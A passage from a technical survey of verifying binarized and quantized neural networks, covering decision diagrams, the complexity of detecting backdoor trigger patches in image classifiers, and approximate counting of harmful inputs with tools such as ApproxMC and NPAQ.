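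A blocking clause can remove many inputs at once if it includes only the bits that matter. For the solution 011, the solver keeps x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 fixed and searches for a value of x₃ that makes F false. There is none, so x₃ doesn't matter, and the shorter clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) blocks both 010 and 011. The trigger pattern x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 has no unnecessary bits, because without either one it would also match a harmless input.

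Shrinking takes one extra query per bit. The choice of patterns affects the length of the list. Two patterns, "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1" and "x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0", cover all four solutions of F. A solver that starts with "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1" needs three, because no single pattern covers both remaining solutions, 001 and 110.

Shrinking harmful inputs to patterns sometimes barely helps. For example, if a single neuron outputs 1 when at least 32 of its 64 input bits are 1, and that output is forbidden, about 10¹⁹ inputs are harmful. Writing them down at a billion per second would take 321 years, and the list would fill about 80 billion gigabytes. Each harmful input shrinks to a pattern of 32 bits set to 1, which covers 4.3 billion inputs. But an input with exactly 32 ones fits only its own pattern, so the list needs a separate pattern for each of the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ such inputs. Writing those patterns at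 the same rate would still take 58 years.

### A diagram instead of a list

The same set has a very short description, because one can recognize its members by reading the bits in order and keeping a running count. A *binary decision diagram* (BDD) takes advantage of this by testing one bit at a time in a fixed order and merging any two partial inputs that lead to the same outcome for every setting of the remaining bits. For the neuron with 64 inputs, 1,056 nodes are enough.

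The three-input network f, which outputs 1 when at least two bits are 1, needs four nodes:

| Node | Bit it tests | If 0 | If 1 | Settings that end in output 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | x₁ | Go to B | Go to C | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| B | x₂, after x₁ = 0 | Output 0 | Go to D | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | x₂, after x₁ = 1 | Go to D | Output 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| D | x₃, after exactly one 1 | Output 0 | Output 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

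The inputs 01 and 10 for the first two bits both lead to D, because only the number of 1s so far affects the rest of the calculation. We calculate the counts in the last column from the bottom of the diagram upwards. At C, for example, x₂ = 1 gives output 1 for either value of x₃, which makes two solutions, and x₂ = 0 leads to D, which adds one more. Counting therefore takes one addition per node, however many solutions there are. To list the solutions, we follow every path that ends in output 1. The path x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 reaches output 1 without testing x₃, so it is also a trigger pattern for class 1.

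Building the diagram once to make later questions easy to answer is an example of *knowledge compilation*. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) explains which properties of a circuit make it easy to count its solutions. If the parts that feed an AND gate share no variables, their counts multiply. If at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time, the counts add. A program can count the solutions in one pass if the circuit has both properties and has NOT gates only at its inputs.

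BDDs have these properties, and so do the more general *sentential decision diagrams* (SDDs), which Shi and colleagues use. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) shows that SDDs are exponentially smaller than BDDs with a fixed order of tests for some functions.

Building the diagram is the hard part. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so the diagram can grow exponentially over a long series of combinations. A BDD's size can depend heavily on the order of its tests, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

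### A digit classifier with 5,900 nodes

Shi and colleagues compiled small networks that tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The neurons have real-valued weights, but their inputs and outputs are bits, so each neuron is a Boolean function. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 is equivalent to "at least two of A, B and ¬C are 1".

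A network for telling 0 from 1 classified 98.74% of test images correctly, and its SDD represents the network's output on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images with only 5,900 nodes. The network's design must have helped keep the SDD small, since two shared-weight layers reduce the 256 pixels to nine bits before the last neuron.

Shi and colleagues used the diagram to extract the shortest trigger pattern in a particular image of a 0. The pattern is three white pixels, and the network outputs "0" whenever those three are white, regardless of the other 253. When they filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0. The network was accurate and had learned this pattern through ordinary training, without anyone planting it.

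Two networks with the same design tell 1 from 2 with 98.18% and 96.93% accuracy. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, it took 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's. Those averages mostly reflect images that look like static. On actual test images, the gap was much smaller, at 4.47 flips against 2.61.

Even a single neuron can be too large to compile if its weights are precise. Shi and colleagues trained neurons with 256 inputs to tell 0 from 1 and rounded the weights. Accuracy was still 98.6% with two digits of precision. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts to compile ran out of memory. BNNs avoid this problem because their weights are only +1, −1 or 0.

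### Where the diagrams grow too large

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compiles BNNs that classify all ten digits. It builds a diagram for each neuron's cardinality constraint. A diagram for "at least k of n" has at most k · (n − k + 1) nodes. It joins these diagrams layer by layer, considering only the combinations of bits that the previous layer can produce. This gives one diagram per class, containing every input the network assigns to that class.

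The first table shows attempts to cover all possible inputs, with a limit of eight hours. The images have few pixels because they were shrunk.

| Input pixels | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Time | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 20 | 12% | Almost 0 | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 25% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 27% | 3 hours | 153 million |
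| 64 | 10 | 49% | Over 8 hours | Unfinished |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the method covered every input only for networks that hardly work. It also may not have been faster than brute force. The 36-pixel network has 69 billion possible inputs, and a program that tested 6.3 million per second, a realistic speed for 25 binary neurons, would have finished in the same three hours. However, brute force would not produce a diagram that can be used to answer further questions. Neither approach is practical for the 64-pixel network, which has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

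Local queries went much better. For these, Zhang and colleagues compiled only the images within r flipped pixels of a given image. The times below are averages over ten images.

| Input pixels | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88% | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 238 s |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | 12 s | 17 s | 11,058 s (one timeout) |
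| 100 | 100 | 75% | 0.7 s | 653 s | Out of memory for all ten |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | 2.0 s | 1,429 s | Out of memory for all ten |

The networks that take larger images were easier to analyze, even though their regions contain far more images. About 320 trillion images lie within six flips of a 784-pixel image. Testing them all at a million images per second would take ten years, but building the diagram for the first network took four minutes. Only 1.27 billion images lie within six flips of a 100-pixel image, and testing them at the same speed would take 21 minutes, yet building the diagrams took more memory than was available. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer matters most. Another likely reason is that six flips out of 784 rarely change a neuron's output, so many neurons are constant throughout the region.

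A finished diagram provides information that a single harmful input can't. For instance, the first network misclassifies some images within two pixel flips of a certain 1, and the diagrams show that it classifies all of them as 2s. They also show which pixels these harmful inputs have in common. Those shared pixels are necessary for the error, whereas a trigger pattern is enough to cause it.

Zhang and colleagues also extracted minimal patterns that force a wrong class, but only for one image of the digit 1 in which the top row of 28 pixels could vary. These patterns make the network classify the image as a 2 or a 5 as long as the other 756 pixels stay the same. They are not guaranteed to work on any other image.

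### Is there a patch that works on every input?

An attacker can often write only part of the input, such as a sticker-sized patch of an image. The defender then wants to know whether any setting of the patch is a trigger pattern:

there is a patch p such that, for all settings r of the rest, the forbidden behaviour occurs on (p, r)

A single SAT call can decide a "there is" statement, or a "for all" statement by searching for an exception. Here a "for all" is nested inside a "there is", which an ordinary SAT formula can't express directly. The formula could include a copy of the network for each setting of the free pixels, but 775 free pixels would require 2⁷⁷⁵ copies.

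A decision diagram that tests the patch bits first shows every trigger pattern directly. Each pattern is a path that reaches the forbidden output before the diagram tests any bit outside the patch. But this method needs a diagram for the whole region, and building that diagram takes the most computation.

The usual alternative is a loop with two solvers. One proposes a patch, and the other looks for an input on which it fails. If there is such an input, the first solver must from then on propose only patches that would have worked on it. In the toy formula F, suppose that the patch covers x₁ and x₂:

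| Round | Proposed x₁x₂ | Value of x₃ on which it fails | Patches that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 00 and 01 |
| 2 | 00 | 0 | 01 |
| 3 | 01 | None (UNSAT) | 01 is a trigger pattern |

The failure in round 1 eliminates 10 as well as 11, because neither makes F true when x₃ = 1. Eliminating several patches at once can make the loop much faster than trying every patch in turn. The loop can also prove that no trigger pattern exists. For example, if the patch covers only x₁, the proposal x₁ = 0 fails on 000, and x₁ = 1 fails with the same x₂ and x₃, so no proposal is left.

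Each failure adds another copy of the network to the first solver's formula, with the rest of the input fixed, so the formula becomes very large if the loop needs hundreds of rounds. In the worst case, each failure eliminates only the patch that caused it, and the loop has to try every patch. For a 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels, this takes at most 512 rounds per position. With 256 grey levels, there are 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patches.

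### Why a few robustness checks can't replace the loop

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. The theorem concerns ReLU networks, the common real-valued networks in which a neuron outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. An instance specifies the network, the patch positions, a finite list of allowed values for each position, linear limits on the inputs, and a target class. Wurm shows that deciding whether some patch forces the target class on every allowed input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

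Σ₂ᵖ is the class of yes-or-no problems of the form "there is a p such that, for all r, a condition holds", where p and r are reasonably short and a computer can quickly check the condition. It is one level above NP in the *polynomial hierarchy*, where each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". "Complete" means that trigger detection is among the hardest problems in the class.

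For the proof, Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts how many clauses of a CNF formula an input satisfies. This count is the score of one class, and the target class has a constant score of m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. The target class therefore wins exactly when at least one clause is false. The toy formula F has four clauses, so the target's score is 3.5. The patch x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 makes the clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) false whatever x₃ is, so the count is at most 3 and the patch is a trigger pattern. In general, finding a trigger means finding a setting of some variables that makes the formula false for every setting of the others, a problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

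The construction is even simpler for BNNs that allow weights of 0. One neuron can compute a clause ("at least 1 of these 3"), and another can check that all m clauses hold. The same hardness result therefore applies to BNNs.

A robustness check tests only a "for all" statement, that every input in a region keeps its class. If one could always detect triggers with a number of such checks that grows polynomially with the size of the network, trigger detection would belong to a smaller complexity class and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class, which most researchers consider very unlikely. So a scanner that makes only a modest number of calls to a robustness verifier must miss triggers, or raise false alarms, on some networks. Wurm notes that well-known scanners use heuristics to search over candidate triggers and test each one.

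The theorem holds only if the patch size can grow with the network. If the patch always consists of nine black-and-white pixels, 512 checks per position are enough for a network of any size. Like the hardness results for SAT, the theorem concerns the worst case, whereas results about cryptographically hidden backdoors concern specially constructed networks.

The proof relies on patch pixels taking values from a finite list. If a pixel can take any real value, the attacker can set it to ½, and Wurm's network then treats both x and ¬x as false. For example, the formula (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u) is always true, so no patch of 0s and 1s triggers its network, but the value ½ does. Wurm therefore could not extend the hardness proof to real-valued patches, and whether they are equally hard remains open.

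Gradient-based scanners search over real-valued patches and often report triggers that nobody planted. Wurm suggests that some of these may rely on in-between values that no real patch could have. This is less convincing for ordinary grey images, where a mid-grey pixel is as legitimate as a black one. Some of the reports may have a simpler explanation, since the three white pixels that Shi and colleagues found suggest that clean networks can contain genuine triggers.

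### A verifier that samples images

An attacker could also use a patch that fools a face recognition system nine times out of ten. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) checks ordinary real-valued networks for triggers like this, which need not work on every image. It defines a trigger as a small patch that replaces the same pixels in every image, and the trigger's success rate as the share of patched images that the network assigns to the target class.

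The core of their method works on a fixed set of images. For each position of the patch, it does the following:

1. It takes one image, lets the patch pixels vary freely and propagates linear bounds through the network. This gives a condition that any patch must meet to send the image to the target class.
2. It repeats this for the other images and joins the conditions with AND.
3. If the conditions contradict each other, no patch at this position works on all the images. Otherwise, it tries to construct a patch that does.

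This resembles the proposal step of the loop above, except that the images are chosen in advance instead of one failure at a time. The method is a form of *abstract interpretation*. Like other methods based on bound propagation, it is incomplete and sometimes returns "unknown".

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks trained on clean handwritten digits, with each of the ten digits as the target, for a total of 510 tasks. The patch was 3 × 3 pixels. They used the first 100 test images, except those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. The method certified 455 tasks (89%), including those on a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons.

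In each certified task, no 3 × 3 patch at any position sends *all* the selected images to the target. This rules out strict trigger patterns of that size, since a patch that worked on every input would also work on these images. The certificate is weak protection against real backdoors, because a single image that resists every patch at a given position is enough to rule out that position. A patch that works on 95% of images has a 99% chance of failing on at least one of 90 independent images.

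To rule out triggers with a lower success rate, Pham and Sun run the method repeatedly on small random sets of images. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so at most about 41% of such sets can be free of attacks. If the method certifies clearly more than 41% of them, they can conclude, with a small chance of error, that no such trigger exists. They use a standard sequential test to decide when there is enough evidence. For one small network and the target 0, the test stopped after 95 sets. This is the minimum for the error rates they chose, so the method must have certified every set.

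This stronger guarantee takes a lot of computing time, and Pham and Sun tried it on only six networks, the largest with five layers of 50 neurons. With sets of five images and a success rate of 90%, they certified three networks for all ten targets and a fourth for nine. Lowering the success rate to 80% requires more sets, and more of the tasks ran out of time. The time limits were two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five.

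In one of the six networks, the search found two patches that each made the network misclassify at least 80% of the test images. The network had been trained on clean data, so nobody had planted these triggers either.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data, in which a fifth of the images had a white square in one corner. The backdoor worked in 33 networks, and the search recovered the white square in all 33, in an average of 50 seconds. The test favoured the search, because they had selected images on which the trigger was known to work.

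The guarantee holds for patches of the stated size that replace pixels, on images like those in the test set. A patch of another shape can be treated as a larger square that contains it, but this loosens the bounds. The guarantee does not apply to triggers that change with the image, such as an added reflection.

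## Counting harmful inputs

Because trained networks nearly always make some errors, a count is often more informative than a SAT solver's yes-or-no answer. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compare two small networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements. For one patient's record, they let two of the 22 measurements vary, which gives 1,089 possible inputs. A SAT solver would give the same answer for both networks, but one misclassifies 12 of these inputs and the other misclassifies 273.

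A count, like a verdict, holds only for the region it covers. On average across 11 such regions, the network with 12 errors did worse than the other, classifying 90.4% of the inputs correctly compared with 95.4%.

A program can test 1,089 inputs one by one, but many regions are far too large for that. Decision diagrams give exact counts but often don't fit in memory. The main alternative is to approximate the count with SAT queries.

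### Counting inputs instead of assignments

A model counter normally counts satisfying assignments to all the variables in a formula, and the formula for a network has many helper variables besides the input bits. If the input determines every helper variable, each harmful input corresponds to exactly one solution, so the count is correct. The full Tseitin transformation has this property, but some shorter encodings don't.

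Baluta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 from the altered network f₂. Only one setting of the two bits satisfies it. The encoding uses one comparator, whose outputs y₁ and y₂ stand for the OR and the AND of the two bits. Since the constraint only requires y₂ to be 1, a short encoding can leave out the clauses that would force an output to be 1:

(¬y₁ ∨ x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬y₂ ∨ x₁) ∧ (¬y₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ y₂

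Here y₂ = 1 forces x₁ and x₃ to be 1, but y₁ can be 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions for a single input. With 20 free variables like y₁, the count would be about a million times too high.

*Projected counting* solves this by counting only the distinct settings of chosen variables, here the input bits, that extend to at least one solution. In the example, the projected count is 1.

Projection removes duplicates, but it can't restore solutions that an encoding has lost. For example, x₁ never appears negated in the formula x₁ ∨ x₂, so a program that only checks satisfiability can safely set it to 1. This reduces the number of solutions from three to two.

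Baluta and colleagues therefore require encodings to be *equicardinal*. Every solution of the original formula must extend to a solution of the encoding, and every solution of the encoding, without its helper variables, must satisfy the original formula. They prove that joining two such encodings with AND preserves this property as long as the two share no helper variables, so checking each neuron's encoding separately is enough.

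The count must also exclude inputs that don't represent anything. In the census data, race has five possible values stored in three bits, which leaves three unused codes. A search might happen to avoid those codes, but a count would include them, so extra clauses rule them out.

### Exact and approximate counts

Baluta and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard by converting a CNF formula into a binarized network, with one neuron per clause and one more to combine their outputs. The toy formula F would become a network of five neurons that outputs 1 for exactly four inputs. The conversion preserves the number of solutions, so a fast exact counter for networks would also work for CNF formulas.

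An approximate count is probably much easier to obtain than an exact one. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) recounts two classic results that show the difference. Seinosuke Toda proved that one exact count is enough to efficiently solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the trigger-pattern problem that Wurm studied. Larry Stockmeyer showed that a randomized algorithm can efficiently find an approximate count if it can call a SAT solver.

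The algorithm needs that help unless randomized algorithms can solve SAT efficiently. An estimate within a constant factor of the true count is zero exactly when the true count is zero, so an approximate counter also decides whether a formula has a solution.

### Halving the solutions at random

The standard approximate counter, ApproxMC, adds random *XOR constraints* to the formula. An XOR constraint requires the number of 1s among certain bits to be odd, or to be even. ApproxMC includes each input bit with probability ½ and chooses odd or even with equal probability. Each input satisfies a constraint with probability ½, so adding one leaves half of the harmful inputs on average.

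A random XOR is less sensitive to patterns in the harmful inputs than fixing a random pixel, which would be a simpler way to cut the input space in half. If every harmful image has a white pixel in one corner, for example, fixing that pixel removes either all of the harmful images or none of them.

The toy formula F is small enough to try every case. Its four solutions are 001, 010, 011 and 110. The constraint "x₁ and x₂ contain an even number of 1s" keeps two of them, 001 and 110, and doubling that count gives the right answer, 4. There are 16 possible XOR constraints on three bits, including two that use no bits at all. Six of them give an estimate of 4, four give 6, four give 2, one gives 8 and one gives 0, so the average estimate is exactly 4.

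These estimates vary a lot because the set is small. The relative error shrinks for larger sets, because whether one input satisfies a random XOR is independent of whether any other particular input does. If N inputs are harmful, the expected number left after m XORs is N/2ᵐ, and the variance is at most that number. When the expected number is 40, the standard deviation is at most 6.3, or about 16%.

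For the common setting ε = 0.8, ApproxMC works as follows:

1. It lists harmful inputs one at a time, using blocking clauses. If there are fewer than 72, it returns the exact number.
2. Otherwise, it draws random XORs and looks for the number m of them at which fewer than 72 harmful inputs remain. Adding an XOR never adds solutions, so the program can jump between values of m instead of trying each in turn.
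3. It lists the remaining harmful inputs and multiplies their number by 2ᵐ.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new XORs and returns the median of the results.

The limit of 72 comes from the formula 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1+ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)². With ε = 0.1, the limit rises to about 1,300, so each round has to list many more inputs.

Suppose a network takes 100 input bits, and that after adding 60 XORs the solver lists 40 harmful inputs and then returns UNSAT. The estimate is 40 × 2⁶⁰, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ harmful inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so about one in 27 billion is harmful. If this estimate is also the median over all rounds, the guarantee for ε = 0.8 is that the true number lies between 2.6 × 10¹⁹ and 8.3 × 10¹⁹ with probability at least 1 − δ. The solver has to list only a few dozen inputs in each round.

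Taking the median makes a wrong answer much less likely. For the median to be too low, at least half of the rounds must be too low. For instance, if each round had a 20% chance of being too low, the median of five would be too low about 6% of the time.

Reaching high confidence can still take many rounds. With ε = 0.8, ApproxMC needed 21 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. Yang and Meel separately analysed the chances that an estimate is too low and too high, and reduced both by rounding the results of individual rounds. Their version needs 5 and 19 rounds for the same settings. On 1,890 general benchmark formulas, it was about four times faster and solved 204 more of them than ApproxMC.

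The XORs also make the formula harder to solve. With 100 input bits, a random XOR involves about 50 of them, and an XOR of 50 bits takes 2⁴⁹ clauses to write directly. ApproxMC's solver, CryptoMiniSat, instead treats the XORs as a system of linear equations and simplifies it by Gauss–Jordan elimination.

### Results for 84 small networks

Baluta and colleagues built a tool called NPAQ, which encodes a binarized network and a forbidden behaviour as a formula and passes it to ApproxMC. They trained 84 networks with one to three hidden layers, either on digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels or on 66-bit census records. The largest network had 53,010 parameters, made up of 51,410 weights and biases and 1,600 batch-normalization constants.

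They set ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 and allowed 24 hours per formula. NPAQ solved 1,025 of the 1,056 formulas, or 97.1%.

| Query | Formulas | Solved | Size of the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassified images near a given image | 960 | 934 | At most 75 million |
| Images with a planted trigger in the target class | 60 | 55 | 2⁹⁶ |
| Effect of a sensitive attribute | 36 | 36 | At most 2⁶⁶ |

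The deepest design, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, accounted for 27 of the 31 failures to finish within the time limit. The number of harmful inputs had little effect on the solving time.

Most of these queries could have been answered by testing every image, without a model counter. In 600 of the 960 robustness queries, an attacker could flip at most two of the 100 pixels, which leaves only 5,051 images to test. The largest queries covered the 75 million images with exactly five flipped pixels. At 10,000 images per second, a program could test them all in about two hours and get an exact count. On the deepest network, NPAQ did not finish 17 of the 30 largest queries within 24 hours.

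The trigger and fairness queries cover too many inputs to test them all. But apart from one result of 0.00%, every share that Baluta and colleagues report for these queries is at least 0.15%, which is large enough for random sampling to estimate well. Approximate counting has a clear advantage only for much rarer behaviours, like the one-in-27-billion example.

The estimates seem far more accurate than the guarantee requires at ε = 0.8. For each fairness comparison, NPAQ separately estimated how often changing the attribute left the predicted income the same, raised it or lowered it. The three shares should add up to 100%, and across the 12 comparisons they add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%. For three of the fairness formulas, Baluta and colleagues also reduced ε from 0.8 to 0.1. The counts changed by about a tenth at most, while the solving time rose 11- to 26-fold.

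Small differences between networks are still hard to interpret. Baluta and colleagues compared ordinary networks with versions trained to resist attacks, and in 11 of 16 comparisons the ordinary network had fewer misclassified images within two flips. The largest gap was 518 against 961, a factor of 1.86. Two estimates that are each within a factor of 1.8 of the same true count can differ by a factor of 3.24, so the guarantee alone can't establish which network had fewer in any of the 16 comparisons. The actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows, but testing all 5,051 images would have given exact counts.

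### Counting without helper variables

ApproxMC originally required every neuron to be encoded as clauses. Yang and colleagues connected it to CryptoMiniSat-BNN, their solver, which keeps two counters for each neuron. The resulting tool, ApproxMC-BNN, works directly on the network's bits and needs no helper variables for the neurons.

They tested it on 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues' benchmark, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query.

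| Counter | How it represents neurons | Queries counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ganak (exact) | Clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | Clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Linear inequalities over bits | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | Directly | 868 |

Another exact counter, PBCount, solved none of the queries. The comparison shows progress among counters, but there are as many queries as there are robustness queries in the table above. If they are the same queries, testing every image would have been a strong competitor, and the comparison leaves it out.

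The improvement was much larger when the counters also had to produce certificates. Certifying a random estimate is harder than certifying an UNSAT verdict. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) first proved that the algorithm meets its guarantee, using a program that checks mathematical proofs. This proof only had to be done once. For each run, a checker then receives the same random bits as the counter and computes which XORs the counter should have used. It confirms that the listed inputs are solutions and uses UNSAT proofs to confirm that the lists are complete.

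A certificate like this shows that the counter followed the algorithm correctly for those random bits. If the bits are unlucky, which happens with probability up to δ, a certified count can still fall outside the stated range. One also has to trust the source of the random bits, and Tan and colleagues found that ApproxMC's own were slightly biased. They also found a bug in how CryptoMiniSat handled XORs and some minor flaws in the published analysis of the algorithm.

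With certificates switched on, the older, clause-based counter finished 663 of the 960 queries, but the checker confirmed only 41 of those counts in time. The newer counter, which handles neurons directly, finished 832, and the checker confirmed 827 of them. On the queries that both pipelines certified, the new pipeline was 218 times faster. The main reason is that a certificate must record the value of every variable in every listed solution, and the clause-based formulas contain very many helper variables.

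### What a share of all inputs means

Dividing the count by the number of inputs in the region gives the probability that an input chosen uniformly at random from the region is harmful. This can be very different from the probability that an input the network receives in use is harmful.

The networks with planted triggers show how large the difference can be. Baluta and colleagues retrained digit classifiers to assign any image containing a certain small pattern to a target class, and saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 passes over the training data. For each saved network, they counted how many of the 2⁹⁶ images containing the pattern went to the target class, and measured the attack's success on test images with the pattern added. The table shows three of the 20 networks, listing the share assigned to the target class first for all images containing the pattern and then for the test images.

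| Hidden layers | Target | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 30 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 | 2.29% / 53.67% | 12.11% / 61.85% | 0.19% / 77.70% |
| 100 | 1 | 42.97% / 43.49% | 70.31% / 74.20% | 42.97% / 67.63% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 19.92% / 8.83% | 13.67% / 8.44% | 25.39% / 11.96% |

In the first network, the attack worked on more than three quarters of the test images after 30 passes, but on only 0.19% of all images with the pattern. In the third network, it worked on a larger share of all images than of test images. For half of the 20 networks, the version with the highest count was not the one with the highest success rate on test images.

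Baluta and colleagues correctly conclude that an attack can succeed on test images and still fail on most other inputs, but almost all of those other inputs look like static. An attacker who wants to get a forged digit past the classifier would care about the 77.70%, so a defender who saw only the 0.19% would badly underestimate the danger. The count also depends on which class the network assigns to static, with or without a trigger. Measuring the attack's effect would therefore also require the count for the network before the attack, as in the comparison of f and f₂.

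Even if a trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 pixels looked like digits, a network that misclassified all of those and nothing else would have a harmful share of only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. This problem is less severe for local queries, since an image with two flipped pixels still looks much like the original.

Fairness counts have the same weakness. In one network, changing the recorded gender from female to male raised the predicted income for 9.13% of records and lowered it for 2.07%. In another, the same change raised the prediction for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%. These percentages give equal weight to every combination of age, occupation, education and other attributes, including combinations that hardly anyone has, so they don't measure the share of actual people the network would treat differently.

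### Giving likely inputs more weight

*Weighted model counting* gives each input a weight, such as its probability, and adds up the weights of the harmful inputs. For the toy formula F, harmful inputs have 50% of the total weight when all inputs are equally likely. If the other two bits are still equally likely to be 0 or 1, this share falls to 30% when x₁ is 1 with probability 0.9 and rises to 70% when that probability is 0.1.

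An ordinary counter can handle simple weights with a few extra variables. For example, to make x₁ equal 1 three quarters of the time, one can add two bits, c₁ and c₂, with the constraint x₁ ⇔ (c₁ ∨ c₂), and count over them instead of x₁. Three of the four settings of c₁ and c₂ give x₁ = 1.

Realistic images are harder, because their pixels depend on one another. One could in principle write a Boolean circuit that turns random bits into realistic images and count the bit strings that produce a harmful one. But the formula would have to include the image generator as well as the classifier, and the count would be only as accurate as the generator. An attacker can also pick an input because it is harmful, however unlikely it is, so a low probability is better evidence of safety from accidents than from attacks. Baluta and colleagues left weighted counting for future work.

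More recent methods for real-valued networks do include a distribution over inputs. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) extends weighted counting to continuous inputs by replacing the sum over solutions with an integral. Someone has to write down the distribution as part of the problem, for example as a formula with linear conditions.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a method for computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of an output under a given input distribution. The method splits the input region and uses bound propagation on each part until the bounds are tight enough. It can also check demographic parity, which compares how often a network gives a favourable result to different groups. On benchmarks from earlier work, it reduced solving times from tens of minutes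 to tens of seconds.

### Counting in real-valued and quantized networks

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) counts harmful inputs in real-valued networks without binarizing them. It represents inputs with limited precision, so that there are finitely many, and proves that counting the harmful ones is #P-complete.

Their exact method calls an ordinary verifier twice for each region, once to look for a harmful input and once to look for a harmless one. If either search finds nothing, every input in the region is of the other kind. Otherwise, the method splits the region in two and repeats both searches on each part. In a small example with two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the method counts 8,951 harmful inputs out of 10,201.

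The exact method took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, resembles ApproxMC but cuts the region along one input variable at a time. It samples some harmful inputs, cuts at the median of their values for that variable so that each side should contain about half of the harmful inputs, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining region is small enough, it counts the harmful inputs there exactly and scales up the result. Even if a cut is unbalanced, each harmful input has a 50% chance of being on the side it keeps, so the scaled count is right on average.

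CountingProVe computes a lower bound on the harmful share. It scales each estimate down slightly and takes the lowest of 350 rounds, so the bound has less than a 1% chance of being too high. Applying the same method to the harmless inputs gives an upper bound.

For one of the two-input networks, the true share was 20.78%, and CountingProVe returned a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes. It also worked on a network with ten inputs and on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The forbidden behaviour there is that "clear of conflict" gets the highest score when another aircraft is distant and much slower. For five of these networks, the ranges took about four hours each:

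| Network | Harmful share |
| --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% |

Marzari and colleagues suggest using such results to choose the safest network, but all five ranges overlap. Random sampling would work much better for shares this large. Ten thousand random inputs would almost instantly narrow each range to about one percentage point, at a similar level of confidence. A follow-up, *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023), aims to speed up the count itself.

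*Quantized* networks use a few bits per value, which places them between binarized and real-valued networks. Downing and colleagues describe their tool, VerQ2, as the first to count harmful inputs for networks with more than one bit per value. They tested it with eight bits. Each neuron's total can be at or below zero, at or above the largest value that fits, or in between. VerQ2 explores the combinations of these cases and uses the solver Z3 to discard the impossible ones. It then lists the misclassified inputs for each remaining combination one by one. The number of combinations can triple with every neuron, although most are impossible in practice.

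The Parkinson's experiment consisted of 160 tests on 16 small networks, with 11 of the 22 measurements allowed to vary slightly. VerQ2 found the exact number of misclassified inputs in 119 tests, usually in about a minute, whereas checking every input would have taken almost a day. But in 114 of those tests the number was zero, which an ordinary verifier could also have shown. In the remaining 41 of the 160 tests, VerQ2 could only give a minimum number, because the list was too long or Z3 could not settle every case.

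The remaining five tests had exact counts above zero. In one, the network misclassified exactly 374 of about 2.95 billion inputs. Testing a million random inputs would have had a 12% chance of finding at least one of those 374.

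## From small classifiers to language models

Some language models already use weights of only −1, 0 and +1, with little loss of quality. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced one such design, BitNet b1.58, named for the roughly 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) of information in a choice among three values. At 3 billion parameters, its ternary (three-valued) model averaged 50.2% on a set of standard tests, compared with 49.7% for an ordinary model of the same size.

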